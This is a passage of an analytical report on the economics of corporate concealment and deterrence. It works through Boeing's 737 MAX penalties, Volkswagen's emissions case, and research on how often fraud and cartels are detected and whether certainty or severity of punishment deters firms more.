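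Some of the families asked a federal appeals court to overturn the outcome and lost on March 31, 2026. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) held that Boeing's breach had ended the 2021 agreement, so any challenge to that agreement was moot. The court also held that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately about the NPA, and that the law on victims' rights did not let it review the merits of the dismissal. It refused to rehear the case on May 22, and its decision took formal effect on June 18, according to the Justice Department's running record of the case, *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Prosecutors can still revive the charge if Boeing breaks the NPA.

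A deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) gets its force from the threat of prosecution. When Boeing broke one, it paid another $1.14 billion but avoided a trial and a conviction. A company that signs a DPA today could reasonably take this as evidence that the threat is weaker than it looks.

### How prosecutors calculated the fine

Federal sentencing guidelines set a company's fine by multiplying a base amount by a number that depends on a "culpability score". The base amount here was Boeing's gain of $243.6 million. Boeing started with 5 points, as every company does. It received 2 more because someone with substantial authority had taken part in the offense or tolerated it, and lost 2 for cooperating and accepting responsibility. A score of 5 sets the multiplier between 1 and 2, so the range was $243.6 million to $487.2 million. In 2021 the prosecutors chose the bottom of the range.

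A separate law, the Alternative Fines Act, caps the fine at twice the gain from the offense or twice the loss it caused. Based on the gain, the cap is also $487.2 million, the total Boeing paid under the two agreements.

Neither amount would deter much on its own. The lower one equals the gain, so it deters only if detection is certain. The higher one deters only if the probability of detection is above 50%. In effect, the cap limits the penalty multiplier, which compensates for violations that go undetected, to 2. The multiplier in the guidelines instead rises with the company's blameworthiness, and nothing in Boeing's score reflected how hard the deception was to discover.

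### The families' case for a larger fine

The victims' families wanted the maximum fine to be based on the loss rather than on Boeing's gain. In a letter to the Justice Department, Cassell (2024), a lawyer for 15 of the families, put the loss at more than $12.39 billion. That would have allowed a fine of up to $24.78 billion, about 50 times the cap based on the gain. He was willing to have $14 billion to $22 billion of the fine suspended if Boeing spent the money on safety (Fortune, 2024).

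In October 2022, after hearing evidence, O'Connor ruled that the conspiracy had directly and proximately harmed the victims, which gave their relatives the rights of crime victims. Naoise Connolly Ryan and other relatives later filed a *Proposed Alternative Statement of Facts* (2024) to show that the deception was wider than the government said. It added to the 55 paragraphs that Boeing and the prosecutors had agreed on.

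The Justice Department (2024) replied that it could prosecute only what it could prove beyond a reasonable doubt, and it did not think it could prove to that standard that the lies caused the crashes or that senior executives took part. O'Connor had made his finding on the balance of probabilities, partly from expert testimony that would not have been admissible before a jury. A trial would therefore have concerned the same two pilots and the same $243.6 million, and would have been close to a repeat of Forkner's trial, which prosecutors had lost. The department also argued that a trial might end without a conviction, and that uncertainty over whether Boeing could keep its government contracts might hurt innocent employees and investors.

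These are good reasons to expect that prosecutors could not have won a larger fine, but they don't show that the gain is a good measure of the offense. Prosecutors based Volkswagen's fine on a discounted estimate of the loss, but they left the loss out of Boeing's entirely, so Boeing's fine would have been the same if nobody had died. The difference in treatment is partly justified, because a buyer of a falsely advertised car loses money whatever happens next, while the harm from Boeing's deception depended on a chain of events between the training report and the crashes.

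The appeals court left the question open. It said the families should have challenged the NPA itself if they thought its calculations were wrong, and that prosecutors had based the fine on the legal maximum they believed they could obtain. In the same opinion, the court stated as background that the crashes happened because pilots were unfamiliar with Boeing's changes to MCAS.

### The fine, the gain and the cost of the grounding

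The United States grounded the MAX on March 13, 2019, three days after the second crash. By rough public estimates, the crashes and the grounding directly cost Boeing around $20 billion, much of it for compensating airlines and building planes it could not deliver. The total is still rising. In August 2026 an Illinois jury awarded $29 million to the family of one victim, a United Nations engineer (Law360, *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*).

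The table divides the official gain by several versions of the penalty.

| Penalty (F) | Amount | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fine in the 2021 agreement | $243.6 million | 100% |
| Highest fine based on the gain | $487.2 million | 50% |
| Everything in the 2021 and 2025 agreements | $3.66 billion | 6.7% |
| Crashes and grounding | About $20 billion | 1.2% |
| Highest fine based on the families' loss figure | $24.78 billion | 1.0% |

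As with Volkswagen, hiding the change turned out to be a terrible deal for the company. Boeing saved $243.6 million and lost perhaps 80 times as much. Criminal fines made up only about 2% of that loss.

However, most of the $20 billion went to compensating airlines and repairing the plane, which Boeing would have had to do after two crashes even if it had told the FAA everything. The prospect of a grounding gives a manufacturer a strong reason to build safe planes, but a reason to be honest only to the extent that honesty makes a crash less likely, for example because pilots who know about a system are better prepared when it malfunctions. The break-even probability of 1.2% therefore overstates how foolish concealment would have looked to a manager who saw no connection between a training report and a crash.

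### Why detection by disaster deters badly

The FAA's training group learned only after Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people, that MCAS could act at low speeds. If only a crash can expose what a company is hiding, the probability of detection is the chance of a crash, times the chance that investigators then find out what the company knew, times the chance that prosecutors can prove it.

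Suppose a manager in 2016 had put these probabilities at 1%, 80% and 50%. The chance of punishment would be 0.4%, so even the highest fine based on the gain would have an expected cost of only about $2 million. A crash would also bring the $20 billion in other losses, whether or not anyone proved the concealment, and a 1% chance of that is an expected loss of $200 million. The total of $202 million is still less than the $243.6 million saving. Only part of the $200 million should count as a cost of concealment, because some crashes could happen even after full disclosure.

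The 1% risk is the weakest assumption here. Anyone who realized how dangerous MCAS was would have put the risk far higher and had every reason to change the plane, while anyone who wrongly believed the plane was safe would have expected no crash, and so no detection. Manufacturers must report changes like this one because they can be wrong about safety, and an outsider may notice the mistake. A penalty that comes only after a disaster relies on the manufacturer's own estimate of the danger, so it deters least when the manufacturer wrongly believes its product is safe, which is the mistake disclosure could correct.

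In theory, punishing a company after harm occurs can still deter it, as in Polinsky and Shavell's example of the chemical tank, but only if the company knows the risk, has to pay for the full harm, and can afford to. Boeing could afford a large penalty, but the people who hid the change probably did not know the risk, and the fine was set without regard to the harm.

Relying on a crash to expose concealment is also slow and depends on chance. Almost two years passed between the simulator session and the first crash, and another two before prosecutors filed the charge. Forkner left Boeing for an airline in July 2018, three months before the crash. A company that hides a similar change and has no accident pays no penalty, and its managers may conclude that hiding such changes is normal and safe.

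The whole truth did not come out even after the Lion Air crash. The second Boeing pilot told the FAA that he had not previously known about MCAS's wider range. He also caused Boeing to give the agency a misleading presentation, which said that Boeing and the FAA had agreed to remove MCAS from the training report but left out what the pilots had known. Boeing's position was then much like Volkswagen's in 2014, when most of the damage was done and confessing meant certain punishment. The second crash, of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, came a little over four months after the first and killed 157 people.

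The FAA's training group could have learned of the wider range much more easily by asking the agency's airworthiness staff, who already knew about it. A routine comparison of the two groups' files in early 2017 would have revealed the discrepancy before any airline had trained its pilots.

Early discovery would have protected passengers, but under the same law on fines it might not have deterred Boeing from hiding the change. If Boeing had not yet saved anything and nobody had suffered a loss, the court could not have based the fine on twice the gain or loss, and the ordinary maximum for a company's felony is $500,000. Boeing would have paid that and then provided the simulator training it would have owed anyway. Leaving aside the damage to its relations with the FAA, it would have risked $500,000 for a chance to save $243.6 million, which is financially worth doing unless the chance of discovery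 is above 99.8%.

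## How likely concealment is to be discovered

Known scandals, such as Volkswagen's, which road tests exposed, and Boeing's, which came to light after two crashes, can't show how often concealment goes undetected, so researchers have to estimate the detection probability, p, indirectly. Most of their evidence concerns accounting fraud and price-fixing, which companies also hide deliberately.

### From suspicion to punishment

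The detection probability, p, is the chance that four steps all happen: someone notices a problem, someone with authority investigates, the investigators prove what the company knew, and a court or regulator imposes a sanction. Suppose the chances of these steps, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened, are 40%, 50%, 60% and 80%. Multiplying them gives a p of only 9.6%, although no single step has less than a 40% chance.

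Because the probabilities multiply, an improvement of a given size raises p most at the weakest stage. Adding 20 percentage points to the chance that someone notices raises p to 14.4%. Adding 20 points to the chance of a sanction once the facts are proved, which makes a sanction certain, raises p only to 12%. The weakest stage can come after people have noticed. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) notes that the SEC failed to act on six substantive complaints about Bernard Madoff, who ran an enormous investment fraud. A few more complaints might have made no difference.

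A company can lose money before the final stage, since customers can leave as soon as they hear of an investigation. Suppose it would lose $100 million in sales once an investigation became public and another $300 million in sanctions at the end. With the same four probabilities, the expected loss is 20% of $100 million plus 9.6% of $300 million, or $48.8 million. Applying 9.6% to the whole $400 million would understate the expected loss, at $38.4 million.

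### What delay does to a penalty

The gain from concealment often comes long before the penalty. A company that can earn 8% a year on its money would need to set aside only $185 million today to pay a $400 million penalty in ten years.

Usually the company knows only that there is some chance of discovery each year. If that chance is always q, the chance of discovery within n years is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If the company also discounts the future at an annual rate r, the expected cost of a penalty F in today's money is F × q/(q + r). The table uses a $400 million penalty and a discount rate of 8%.

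| Annual chance of discovery | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Expected cost today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% | $80 million |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% | $222 million |
| 15% | 56% | 80% | 96% | $261 million |

In every row, the concealment is eventually discovered. But when the chance of discovery is 2% a year, the threat of a penalty is no worse for the company than a 20% chance of paying the $400 million immediately. The formula overstates the effect of delay when the penalty grows over time, as Volkswagen's presumably did with every car it sold.

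Delay matters even more to a manager who plans to leave the company. If the chance of discovery is 2% a year, the secret has only an 8% chance of coming out within four years.

### The Arthur Andersen experiment

Enforcement records contain only the violations that were discovered. If they hold 30 cases, companies may have committed 40 violations or 3,000. A rise in cases could mean better detection or more offending. Researchers need a group of companies whose secrets suddenly became much easier to find.

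The accounting firm Arthur Andersen provided one. It audited the energy company Enron and collapsed soon after Enron's accounting scandal broke in late 2001. Andersen's other clients had to hire new auditors, who had strong reason to look for problems they might otherwise inherit. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also searched those clients for a scandal like Enron's.

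Dyck, Morse and Zingales compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other American companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. If misconduct had been equally common in both groups, and if the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at Andersen's former clients, then the normal detection rate is

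share of other companies exposed ÷ share of former Andersen clients exposed.

For example, if misconduct surfaced at 6% of the former clients and 2% of the others, the normal detection rate would be one-third. The researchers compared the two groups on four measures of misconduct.

| Measure | Cases | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors helped expose | 21 | 0.29 |
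| Corrections to accounts, other than clerical ones | 168 | 0.34 |
| Securities fraud lawsuits by shareholders | 63 | 0.47 |
| SEC accounting enforcement actions | 59 | 0.52 |

Their best estimate is that 33% of frauds are discovered (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%), which means about two out of three stay hidden. The estimate combines frauds exposed by auditors with corrected accounts, because those are what a suspicious new auditor is most likely to find.

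The same figure can be used to estimate how common fraud is. In an average year from 1998 to 2005, 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that eventually led to a shareholder lawsuit. Dividing by 0.33 gives an estimate of about 10% for all fraud, detected or not, with an interval of 7% to 14%. Dividing instead by 0.47, the rate for the lawsuits themselves, gives about 7%. The term "fraud" is used loosely here, since the companies almost always settled before anyone had to prove intent.

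Both assumptions could be wrong. If misconduct had been 1.5 times as common among Andersen's clients as at other companies, the true detection rate would be about 50%. If the scrutiny exposed only three-quarters of the clients' misconduct, it would be about 25%. Dyck and colleagues consider the second error more likely, so they treat their estimates of the detection rate as upper bounds.

Andersen's clients showed no sign of having been worse than other companies. From 1998 to 2000, they were not significantly worse on any of eight measures, including statistical scores for suspicious accounts. By 2004–2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded, misconduct came to light at similar rates in both groups, although there were so few cases that a real difference could have gone undetected.

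With only 21 cases, the estimate for auditor-exposed fraud is fragile, and it doubles to 0.59 if communications and transport companies are left out. The estimate for corrected accounts stays between 0.30 and 0.40 whichever industry or region the researchers exclude. The one-third figure is therefore best supported for corrected accounts, the mildest kind of misconduct in the study.

The estimate may also understate the chance that a fraud is ever discovered, because the comparison covers just over two years and some frauds that the other companies were still hiding at the end of 2003 may have surfaced later. Other methods give very different answers. Dyck and colleagues cite a 2018 model by Zakolyukina, in which 73% of chief executives manipulated their accounts and only 6% of the manipulation came to light.

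If Volkswagen had faced a one-third chance of detection and known that being caught would cost the €33 billion it eventually lost, it would have expected to lose money by cheating, since the break-even chance of detection was about 13%. With penalties like those in earlier emissions cases, the break-even chance was about 82% even with the cost of repairs, so Volkswagen would have expected to profit.

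### Estimates for cartels

A cartel is a group of companies that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up a market. Estimates of cartel detection usually give the chance of being caught in a given year, so they aren't directly comparable with the one-third figure for fraud.

*Price Fixing* (Bryant and Eckard, 1991) used how long known cartels had lasted to estimate the chance that a cartel would end in a given year. If most ended quickly, that chance must be high. *Cartels* (Combe, Monnier and Legal, 2008) applied the method to the European Union, and *Probability of cartel detection in Spain* (García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín, 2019) applied it to Spain. Ivaldi and colleagues (2015) produced a higher estimate for developing countries.

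Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, used an ecologists' method for counting animals to estimate how likely cartels are to be discovered. If a biologist tags and releases 100 fish, and 10 of 50 fish caught later have tags, the first catch probably took about a fifth of the population. Ormosi used a more elaborate version that allows the population to change. In place of tagged fish, he used 492 companies that the European Commission had caught in cartels, 94 of them more than once. Park and colleagues (2018) estimated the chance of punishment rather than discovery, because a cartel member that confesses first may escape a fine.

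| Estimate | Cartels studied | Annual probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bryant and Eckard | United States, 1961–1988 | At most 13–17% |
| Combe and colleagues | European Union, 1969–2007 | About 13% |
| García-Verdugo and colleagues | Spain, 2011–2018 | At most 10.7% |
| Ivaldi and colleagues | Developing countries, 1995–2013 | 24% |
| Ormosi | European Union, 1985–2005 | Mostly under 20%, often under 10% |
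| Park and colleagues | United States, 1970–2009 | 9–23% (punishment) |

The agreement among these figures is less reassuring than it looks, because the estimates based on duration measure how often cartels end, whether the authorities catch them or the members fall out. Harrington and Wei showed this in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us about the Duration*, and estimated that combined chance at 17% a year. If 15% of cartels end each year, nearly all are eventually caught when 14% are discovered and only about 1% fall apart unnoticed, but nearly all escape when those two figures are reversed. The known cartels could have lasted equally long in both cases, so their durations give only an upper limit on the annual chance of detection and cannot show what share escapes.

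Many people have missed this. In a 2014 brief to an American appeals court, economists cited such estimates as evidence that more than two-thirds of conspiracies go undetected. Harrington and Wei mention that one of the two of them had also misread the figures.

The annual probability of discovery is also often mistaken for the lifetime probability. According to the summary of Ormosi's paper, fewer than one-fifth of all cartels are discovered, but his figures are for a single year. A cartel that runs for six years with a 15% chance of discovery each year has a 62% chance of being discovered. If the true annual chance is 5%, the total is 26%.

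Davies and Ormosi simulated the harm that cartels cause. On their cautious assumptions, undetected cartels do at least twice as much harm as detected ones, so detected cartels account for at most a third of the total. That is close to the one-third figure for accounting fraud, but it measures harm rather than the number of cases and depends heavily on the assumptions.

### Who finds fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find the person or organization that first brought it to light. In about 30% of cases, the company itself revealed the problem, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis.

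Employees exposed 17% of the remaining cases, more than any other group. Short sellers exposed 14.5%, and journalists and industry regulators 13% each. Auditors and the SEC, whose job was to catch fraud, exposed only 10.5% and 7%. Journalists played a larger role in the biggest cases, and their share rose to almost a quarter when the researchers weighted cases by the size of fines and settlements.

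Access to inside information raised a group's chance of being the one to expose a fraud by 15 percentage points, and a financial reward raised it by 23. Because these figures describe only who exposed the frauds that surfaced, they don't show how many more would surface if everyone had better access or a reward.

The best evidence on rewards comes from healthcare. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the American government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. The government pays for much of American healthcare, so employees there can often claim this reward. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The difference remained after accounting for regulation and for how hierarchical each industry was. Weak lawsuits were no more common in healthcare, which is some evidence against the worry that rewards encourage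 false accusations.

Without a reward, employees have little to gain from exposing their company. Of those whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost important responsibilities. In 2002 Congress gave corporate whistleblowers more protection against dismissal, but afterwards the share of cases exposed by employees fell from 18% to 13%. Dyck and colleagues suggest that keeping one's current job does little to make up for being ostracized.

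A reward can make reporting a violation financially worthwhile. Suppose an engineer expects to earn $3 million over the rest of a career and would lose all of it by reporting. If there is a 10% chance that the government will recover $400 million, a 15% share is worth $6 million on average. The three settled rewards in the sample were $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, but they took five to ten years to arrive.

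### How technical concealment differs

The one-third estimate doesn't apply directly to technical concealment, partly because different people are able to discover it. Auditors, analysts and short sellers, who work mainly from financial information, made almost 40% of the outside discoveries in the whistleblower study. Public companies have to publish accounts in a standard form, which outsiders can search for suspicious patterns. One statistical model identified 71% of the most important accounting violations in cases that weren't used to build it. There is usually no equivalent public record of engineering test results, and many of the people who could interpret them work for the industry. Dyck and colleagues also doubt that journalists will catch smaller and more technical violations.

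A fixed test helps the company even more. A regulator who repeats a test that the company has designed its product to pass gets the same clean result every time. The earlier table, in which a 10% annual chance of discovery grows to 65% in a decade, doesn't apply here because it assumes that each year brings a new chance of discovery. Volkswagen's cars could have kept passing the official test for another ten years. Changing the test, or running it somewhere unexpected, would raise p more than repeating it.

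In other ways technical concealment is easier to find. Outsiders can measure the exhaust of a company's cars, as the West Virginia team did, even though they can't open its ledgers. The evidence is also harder to destroy, because removing software from half a million cars unnoticed is more difficult than shredding a memo. Olympus, a Japanese manufacturer, hid a $730 million investment loss for about 20 years with accounting tricks and bad acquisitions. Concealment in a physical product used by the public might not have lasted that long.

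However, measuring what a product does may not be enough to prove concealment, because investigators also need evidence of what the company knew about it. This is why Volkswagen could hold off regulators for so long after the road tests. Internal messages may be the only such evidence, as they were in Boeing's case.

Complex products involve many people, any of whom might talk. Harrington and Wei make the same point about larger cartels. If 50 employees knew a secret and each had an independent 2% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance of a leak that year would be 64%. But colleagues share managers, loyalties and fears, so their decisions aren't independent. Some of Volkswagen's engineers objected to its emissions-cheating software in 2006, but the employee who defied the company by telling regulators did so only in 2015. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed fewer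 frauds in industries with steeper hierarchies. Some insiders may also know what the technology does without knowing that the regulator hasn't been told.

These differences matter most for a test result that never leaves the company. Outsiders have no product or published figures to check, so discovery depends almost entirely on an employee who understands the result, knows that the company should have disclosed it, and is willing to risk their career. A one-third chance of discovery is probably too optimistic for this kind of concealment.

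## Whether certainty of detection deters firms more than larger penalties

Criminologists often claim that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. If this is also true of companies, a government that wants less concealment should hire investigators before it raises fines. In Becker's formula, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect on a risk-neutral company as doubling the penalty, so any advantage of certainty has to come from something the formula leaves out.

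The chance of detection also cannot exceed 100%, so a government can raise a 20% chance at most fivefold, while a legislature can raise a fine fiftyfold.

### Risk, delay and ability to pay

Risk-averse offenders respond more to larger penalties, while those who like risk respond more to a higher chance of detection. Shareholders with stock in many companies have little reason to fear a fine on one of them, but an executive whose wealth and career depend on a single company has much more to fear. If executives expect to suffer along with the company, their risk aversion makes larger penalties work better than more certain detection, contrary to the usual claim.

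Experiments on how people experience losses, however, suggest that more certain detection deters more than larger penalties. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2011), in *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory*, describe evidence that people become less sensitive to each additional loss. An executive who reacts this way dreads an $800 million fine less than twice as much as a $400 million one, so doubling the chance of the smaller fine would deter them more than doubling its size.

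Delay is a good reason to prefer more certain detection over longer sentences when the punishment is prison. Someone who discounts the future at 20% a year gives a ten-year sentence only about 40% more weight than a five-year sentence, because the extra years are far off. A fine is different because the company pays the extra money at the same time as the rest. In the earlier example of a $400 million penalty with a 2% annual chance of discovery and an 8% discount rate, the expected cost today was $80 million. Doubling the annual chance raises it to $133 million, while doubling the penalty raises it to $160 million. Doubling the penalty has the larger effect here because the company would be caught eventually anyway, and a higher annual chance only makes that happen sooner.

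The clearest reason to favor surer detection over larger penalties is that a company can't pay more than it has. If a firm worth $1 billion faces a 10% chance of a $1 billion fine, raising the fine to $2 billion doesn't increase its expected loss, but raising the chance to 20% doubles it.

### Huge penalties with tiny odds

Becker's reasoning implies that even a tiny chance of punishment could stop all crime if the state can make punishments as harsh as it likes. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm described this policy as hanging offenders with probability zero. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2010), in *Hang 'em with probability zero*, ask why it doesn't work, and they connect the puzzle to drivers' use of seat belts and mobile phones. Many drivers use their phones at the wheel even though they risk death, which is worse than any fine.

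Economists have offered several explanations for this puzzle, including that some offenders like risk or can't pay, and that the public won't accept severe punishments for small offenses. Switching to another theory of choice under risk doesn't solve it, because Dhami and al-Nowaihi proved that Becker's conclusion also holds under the two main rivals to the standard theory. One of these, cumulative prospect theory, assumes that people give small probabilities too much weight, which should make rare punishments more frightening. That seems to happen with taxes. In *Why Do People Pay Taxes?*, Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2009) note that people evade less than a calculating taxpayer would, given the actual audit odds and penalties.

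Certainty of detection may deter firms more than larger penalties because people exaggerate low probabilities but ignore extremely low ones. *Composite Prospect Theory* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2010) models this pattern. If a manager treats any chance below 1% as zero, a 0.5% chance of a $40 billion loss has no effect on the manager, although its expected cost is $200 million. Increasing the loss to $400 billion would not change that, but raising the chance to 2% would lead the manager to take the penalty into account.

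This gives certainty an advantage only near the point where people start ignoring the risk. That advantage could matter for a test result known to a few loyal colleagues, who may think discovery practically impossible, but it matters much less at the one-in-three detection rate researchers have estimated for accounting fraud.

### Wrong beliefs about the odds

Managers have to guess the probability of detection. *Optimal Sanctions When Individuals Are Imperfectly Informed About the Probability of Apprehension* (Bebchuk and Kaplow, 1992) compares two policies with the same expected penalty of 10, assuming that half of potential offenders overestimate the probability by one percentage point and half underestimate it by one point.

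| Belief about the probability | 2% chance of losing 500 | 10% chance of losing 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One point too high | 15 | 11 |
| Correct | 10 | 10 |
| One point too low | 5 | 9 |

If offenders would gain 8, the rare, severe penalty fails to deter the half who underestimate its probability, while the likelier, milder penalty deters everyone. This advantage remains as long as the error shrinks relative to the true probability when that probability rises, even if the error doesn't stay at one point. Bebchuk and Kaplow thought this pattern plausible but wanted researchers to test it.

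However, the same table can also support rare, severe penalties. If offenders stand to gain 12, which is more than the correct expected penalty, the likelier, milder penalty deters nobody, while the rare, severe one deters those who overestimate the odds. Random errors in estimating the odds therefore favor certainty only if the expected penalty is large enough to deter someone who knows the true odds.

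Managers may also learn from what the regulator does. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models a firm that, after some time without an audit, begins to suspect that the inspector cannot carry one out. An inspector who becomes more eager to audit may then fail to restore deterrence, because the firm doubts the inspector's ability rather than willingness. An actual audit helps even if it finds nothing, because it proves that the inspector can do the job.

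Firms can look up the maximum penalty in the law, but not what they would actually pay. Volkswagen said it had estimated its likely fine from earlier settlements, which were a tiny fraction of the legal maximum. To convince firms that they face a larger penalty, a regulator may first have to catch a firm and impose one.

### How regulators react to larger penalties

The analysis so far holds the probability of detection fixed when the penalty changes. But a regulator might inspect less once it expects a larger penalty to deter firms. The political scientist George Tsebelis analyzed this possibility with an inspection game, in which offenders and enforcers each respond to what the other does.

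Suppose an inspection costs a regulator $1 million, always finds any concealment, and is worth $10 million to the regulator when it does. Inspecting is worthwhile if more than 10% of firms are concealing. A firm that would gain $100 million by concealing, and lose $400 million if caught, will conceal if the chance of inspection is below 25%. In equilibrium, 10% of firms conceal and the regulator inspects 25% of all firms. If fewer concealed, the regulator would stop inspecting and concealment would become profitable again.

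Doubling the penalty to $800 million lowers the chance of inspection needed to deter a firm to 12.5%. The regulator then inspects half as often, and 10% of firms still conceal. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes Tsebelis's result that the size of the penalty affects how often the law is enforced but not the crime rate. Cheaper inspections do reduce concealment. If an inspection cost $500,000 and the penalty were still $400 million, 5% of firms would conceal, and the regulator would still inspect 25% of all firms.

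This result depends on the regulator inspecting only when it expects to gain. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) finds that severe penalties deter if the regulator is committed to gathering information. A law requiring it to inspect 20% of firms every year would be one such commitment. Raising the penalty from $400 million to $600 million would then deter the firms in the example, because the regulator couldn't respond by inspecting less.

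### What studies of companies have found

Yeager (2016), in *The Elusive Deterrence of Corporate Crime*, concludes that companies respond less to legal threats than the classic deterrence model implies. Companies once seemed ideal targets for deterrence because they exist to make profits and keep costs down, and their executives have status and income to lose.

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) is the largest review of the evidence. It found 265 eligible studies, on offenses from pollution to price-fixing, and averaged the results for each type of enforcement. The "regulatory policy" category comes closest to measuring certainty because it includes inspections and agency resources, while punitive sanctions come closest to measuring severity. The table shows the results for companies from cross-sectional studies, which compare firms at one point in time. Positive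 numbers mean less offending.

| Type of enforcement | Results averaged | Measure | Average effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | 5 | Difference between groups | 0.02 (0.00 to 0.04) |
| Punitive sanctions | 10 | Correlation | 0.08 (−0.02 to 0.18) |
| Punitive sanctions | 5 | Difference between groups | 0.20 (−1.10 to 1.50) |
| Regulatory policy | 18 | Correlation | −0.06 (−0.18 to 0.06) |
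| Regulatory policy | 8 | Difference between groups | 0.87 (0.44 to 1.30) |
| Several types together | 6 | Correlation | 0.11 (0.01 to 0.22) |

The differences are in standard deviations, so 0.87 is a large effect. It appears to support certainty strongly, but the 18 correlations for the same kind of enforcement point slightly the other way. Inspectors may visit suspicious companies more often, which would make inspections look as if they cause violations. Most of the studies couldn't rule out problems like this. Combining several types of enforcement has a statistically significant but small effect, with a correlation of 0.11 that explains only about 1% of the variation in offending.

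None of these categories isolates the effect of certainty or severity. A company that sees a rival fined learns something about both its chances of being caught and the size of the fine. Across companies, individuals and regions, only 4 of the 25 averages were statistically significant, and weaker research designs tended to show more deterrence.

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a later paper by much of the same team, analyzed 80 results from 58 studies. It found that regulatory policy was the only approach that significantly deterred companies on its own, though not consistently, while combined approaches deterred them consistently. The researchers recommended regular inspections combined with education or cooperation. The criminologist Braithwaite (2016) welcomed the review in *In Search of Donald Campbell* but warned that the studies behind most of its tests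 had limits.

The evidence doesn't show that penalties are useless either. The handbook chapter *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2021), which relies heavily on the same research, reports some evidence that fines work, but apparently only in the short term and only when they are very high. It calls the effects of regulatory sanctions on corporations "wildly inconsistent". Severe punishment has also rarely been tested. *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026), a review of 33 studies that followed companies over time, notes that companies rarely face criminal sanctions. It adds that too much oversight might provoke some firms into defiance.

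CrimeSolutions' *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a rating on a US Justice Department website, labels these strategies "Ineffective", but "Unproven" would be fairer. For regulatory policy, the rating cites the 18 correlations and doesn't mention the eight group comparisons that found a large effect.

Surveys of managers can separate certainty from severity more cleanly. In a vignette survey, participants read about someone with an opportunity to break the law and rate how likely they would be to do the same. Researchers can vary the chance of discovery and the punishment independently, but participants risk nothing by their answers. Simpson and colleagues pooled such surveys with studies of real behavior. For individuals, the average correlation was 0.03 for punitive sanctions (not significant) and 0.10 for regulatory policy (significant). That fits the claim about certainty, but the second figure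 comes from only two studies. In *Corporate Crime, Law, and Social Control*, Simpson argues that criminal punishment is unlikely to deter either companies or their managers.

Research on street crime supports certainty of detection more clearly, partly for reasons that don't apply to companies. The economist Michael Mueller-Smith found that long prison sentences often turn prisoners into career criminals, according to the University of Michigan Population Studies Center's *Mueller-Smith's work contradicts Becker's theory* (2015). A larger fine doesn't have this drawback, because it doesn't put a company among criminals or cut it off from legal work for years.

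### When detection is the limiting factor

Certainty of detection matters more than the size of the penalty when the penalty is already large enough, as an example from data protection illustrates. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, consider a company deciding whether to protect personal data as Indian law requires. Compliance costs 10 crore rupees a year (a crore is 10 million). If the company doesn't comply and is punished, it faces a maximum fine of 250 crore and an assumed 100 crore of damage to its reputation. Complying is therefore cheaper if the probability of punishment is above 10/350, or 2.9%. They assume a probability of 15%, at which breaking the law costs 52.5 crore on average, about five times the cost of complying. They conclude that the penalty is already large enough and that deterrence depends on the regulator's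 capacity to detect violations.

The 2.9% probability covers both the chance that a data breach occurs and the chance that the regulator detects and punishes it. If poor safeguards led to a breach in only 5% of years, the regulator would have to punish 57% of breaches to reach 2.9%, and an understaffed regulator could easily fall short of that.

But detection is the limiting factor only because the potential loss is 35 times the cost of complying. The penalty would be the limiting factor if the regulator usually imposed a fine of 2 crore and reputational damage came to another 10 crore. The break-even probability would then be 83%, and even tripling the chance of punishment from 15% to 45% would raise the expected loss only to 5.4 crore, still less than the cost of complying.

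Darapaneni and colleagues also recommend improving detection through more accurate and better-targeted checks rather than more auditors. In their example, an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 safeguards, and has an 80% chance of spotting a fault in any safeguard checked, has a 32% chance of finding a particular fault in one audit and a 69% chance over three independent annual audits. But perfect accuracy would raise the chance in a single audit only to 40%, while checking 16 safeguards would raise it to 64%. Their advice makes sense if automation makes accuracy almost free, as they expect, and if auditors can tell which safeguards are most likely to fail.

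### Volkswagen and Boeing

When Volkswagen's engineers chose to cheat, detection and penalties were both weak. By the earlier estimates, cheating saved about $450 per car, and being caught would have cost $546 per car, including a $96 fine. If the chance of detection was one-third, the expected cost of being caught was $182 per car.

Doubling the chance of detection would have raised the expected penalty to $364, still less than the saving from cheating. Doubling the total penalty, by raising the fine from $96 to $642, would have had the same effect. Doing both would have raised the expected penalty to $728 and made cheating unprofitable. Better road tests alone could have deterred Volkswagen only if they made detection very likely, or if the company expected to lose something like the €33 billion it eventually lost.

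In Boeing's case, the law capped the fine, so prosecutors could have raised the expected fine only by making detection more likely. But the cap was $500,000 if the FAA discovered the omission early enough. Raising the chance of early discovery from 10% to 90% would have added only $400,000 to the expected fine for hiding a change worth $243.6 million.

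## How large a penalty must be, and why raising it can fail

When detection is unlikely and hard to improve, the penalty has to make up for the cases that escape. A company conceals if its gain exceeds p × F, so a penalty deters it only if

F > G/p.

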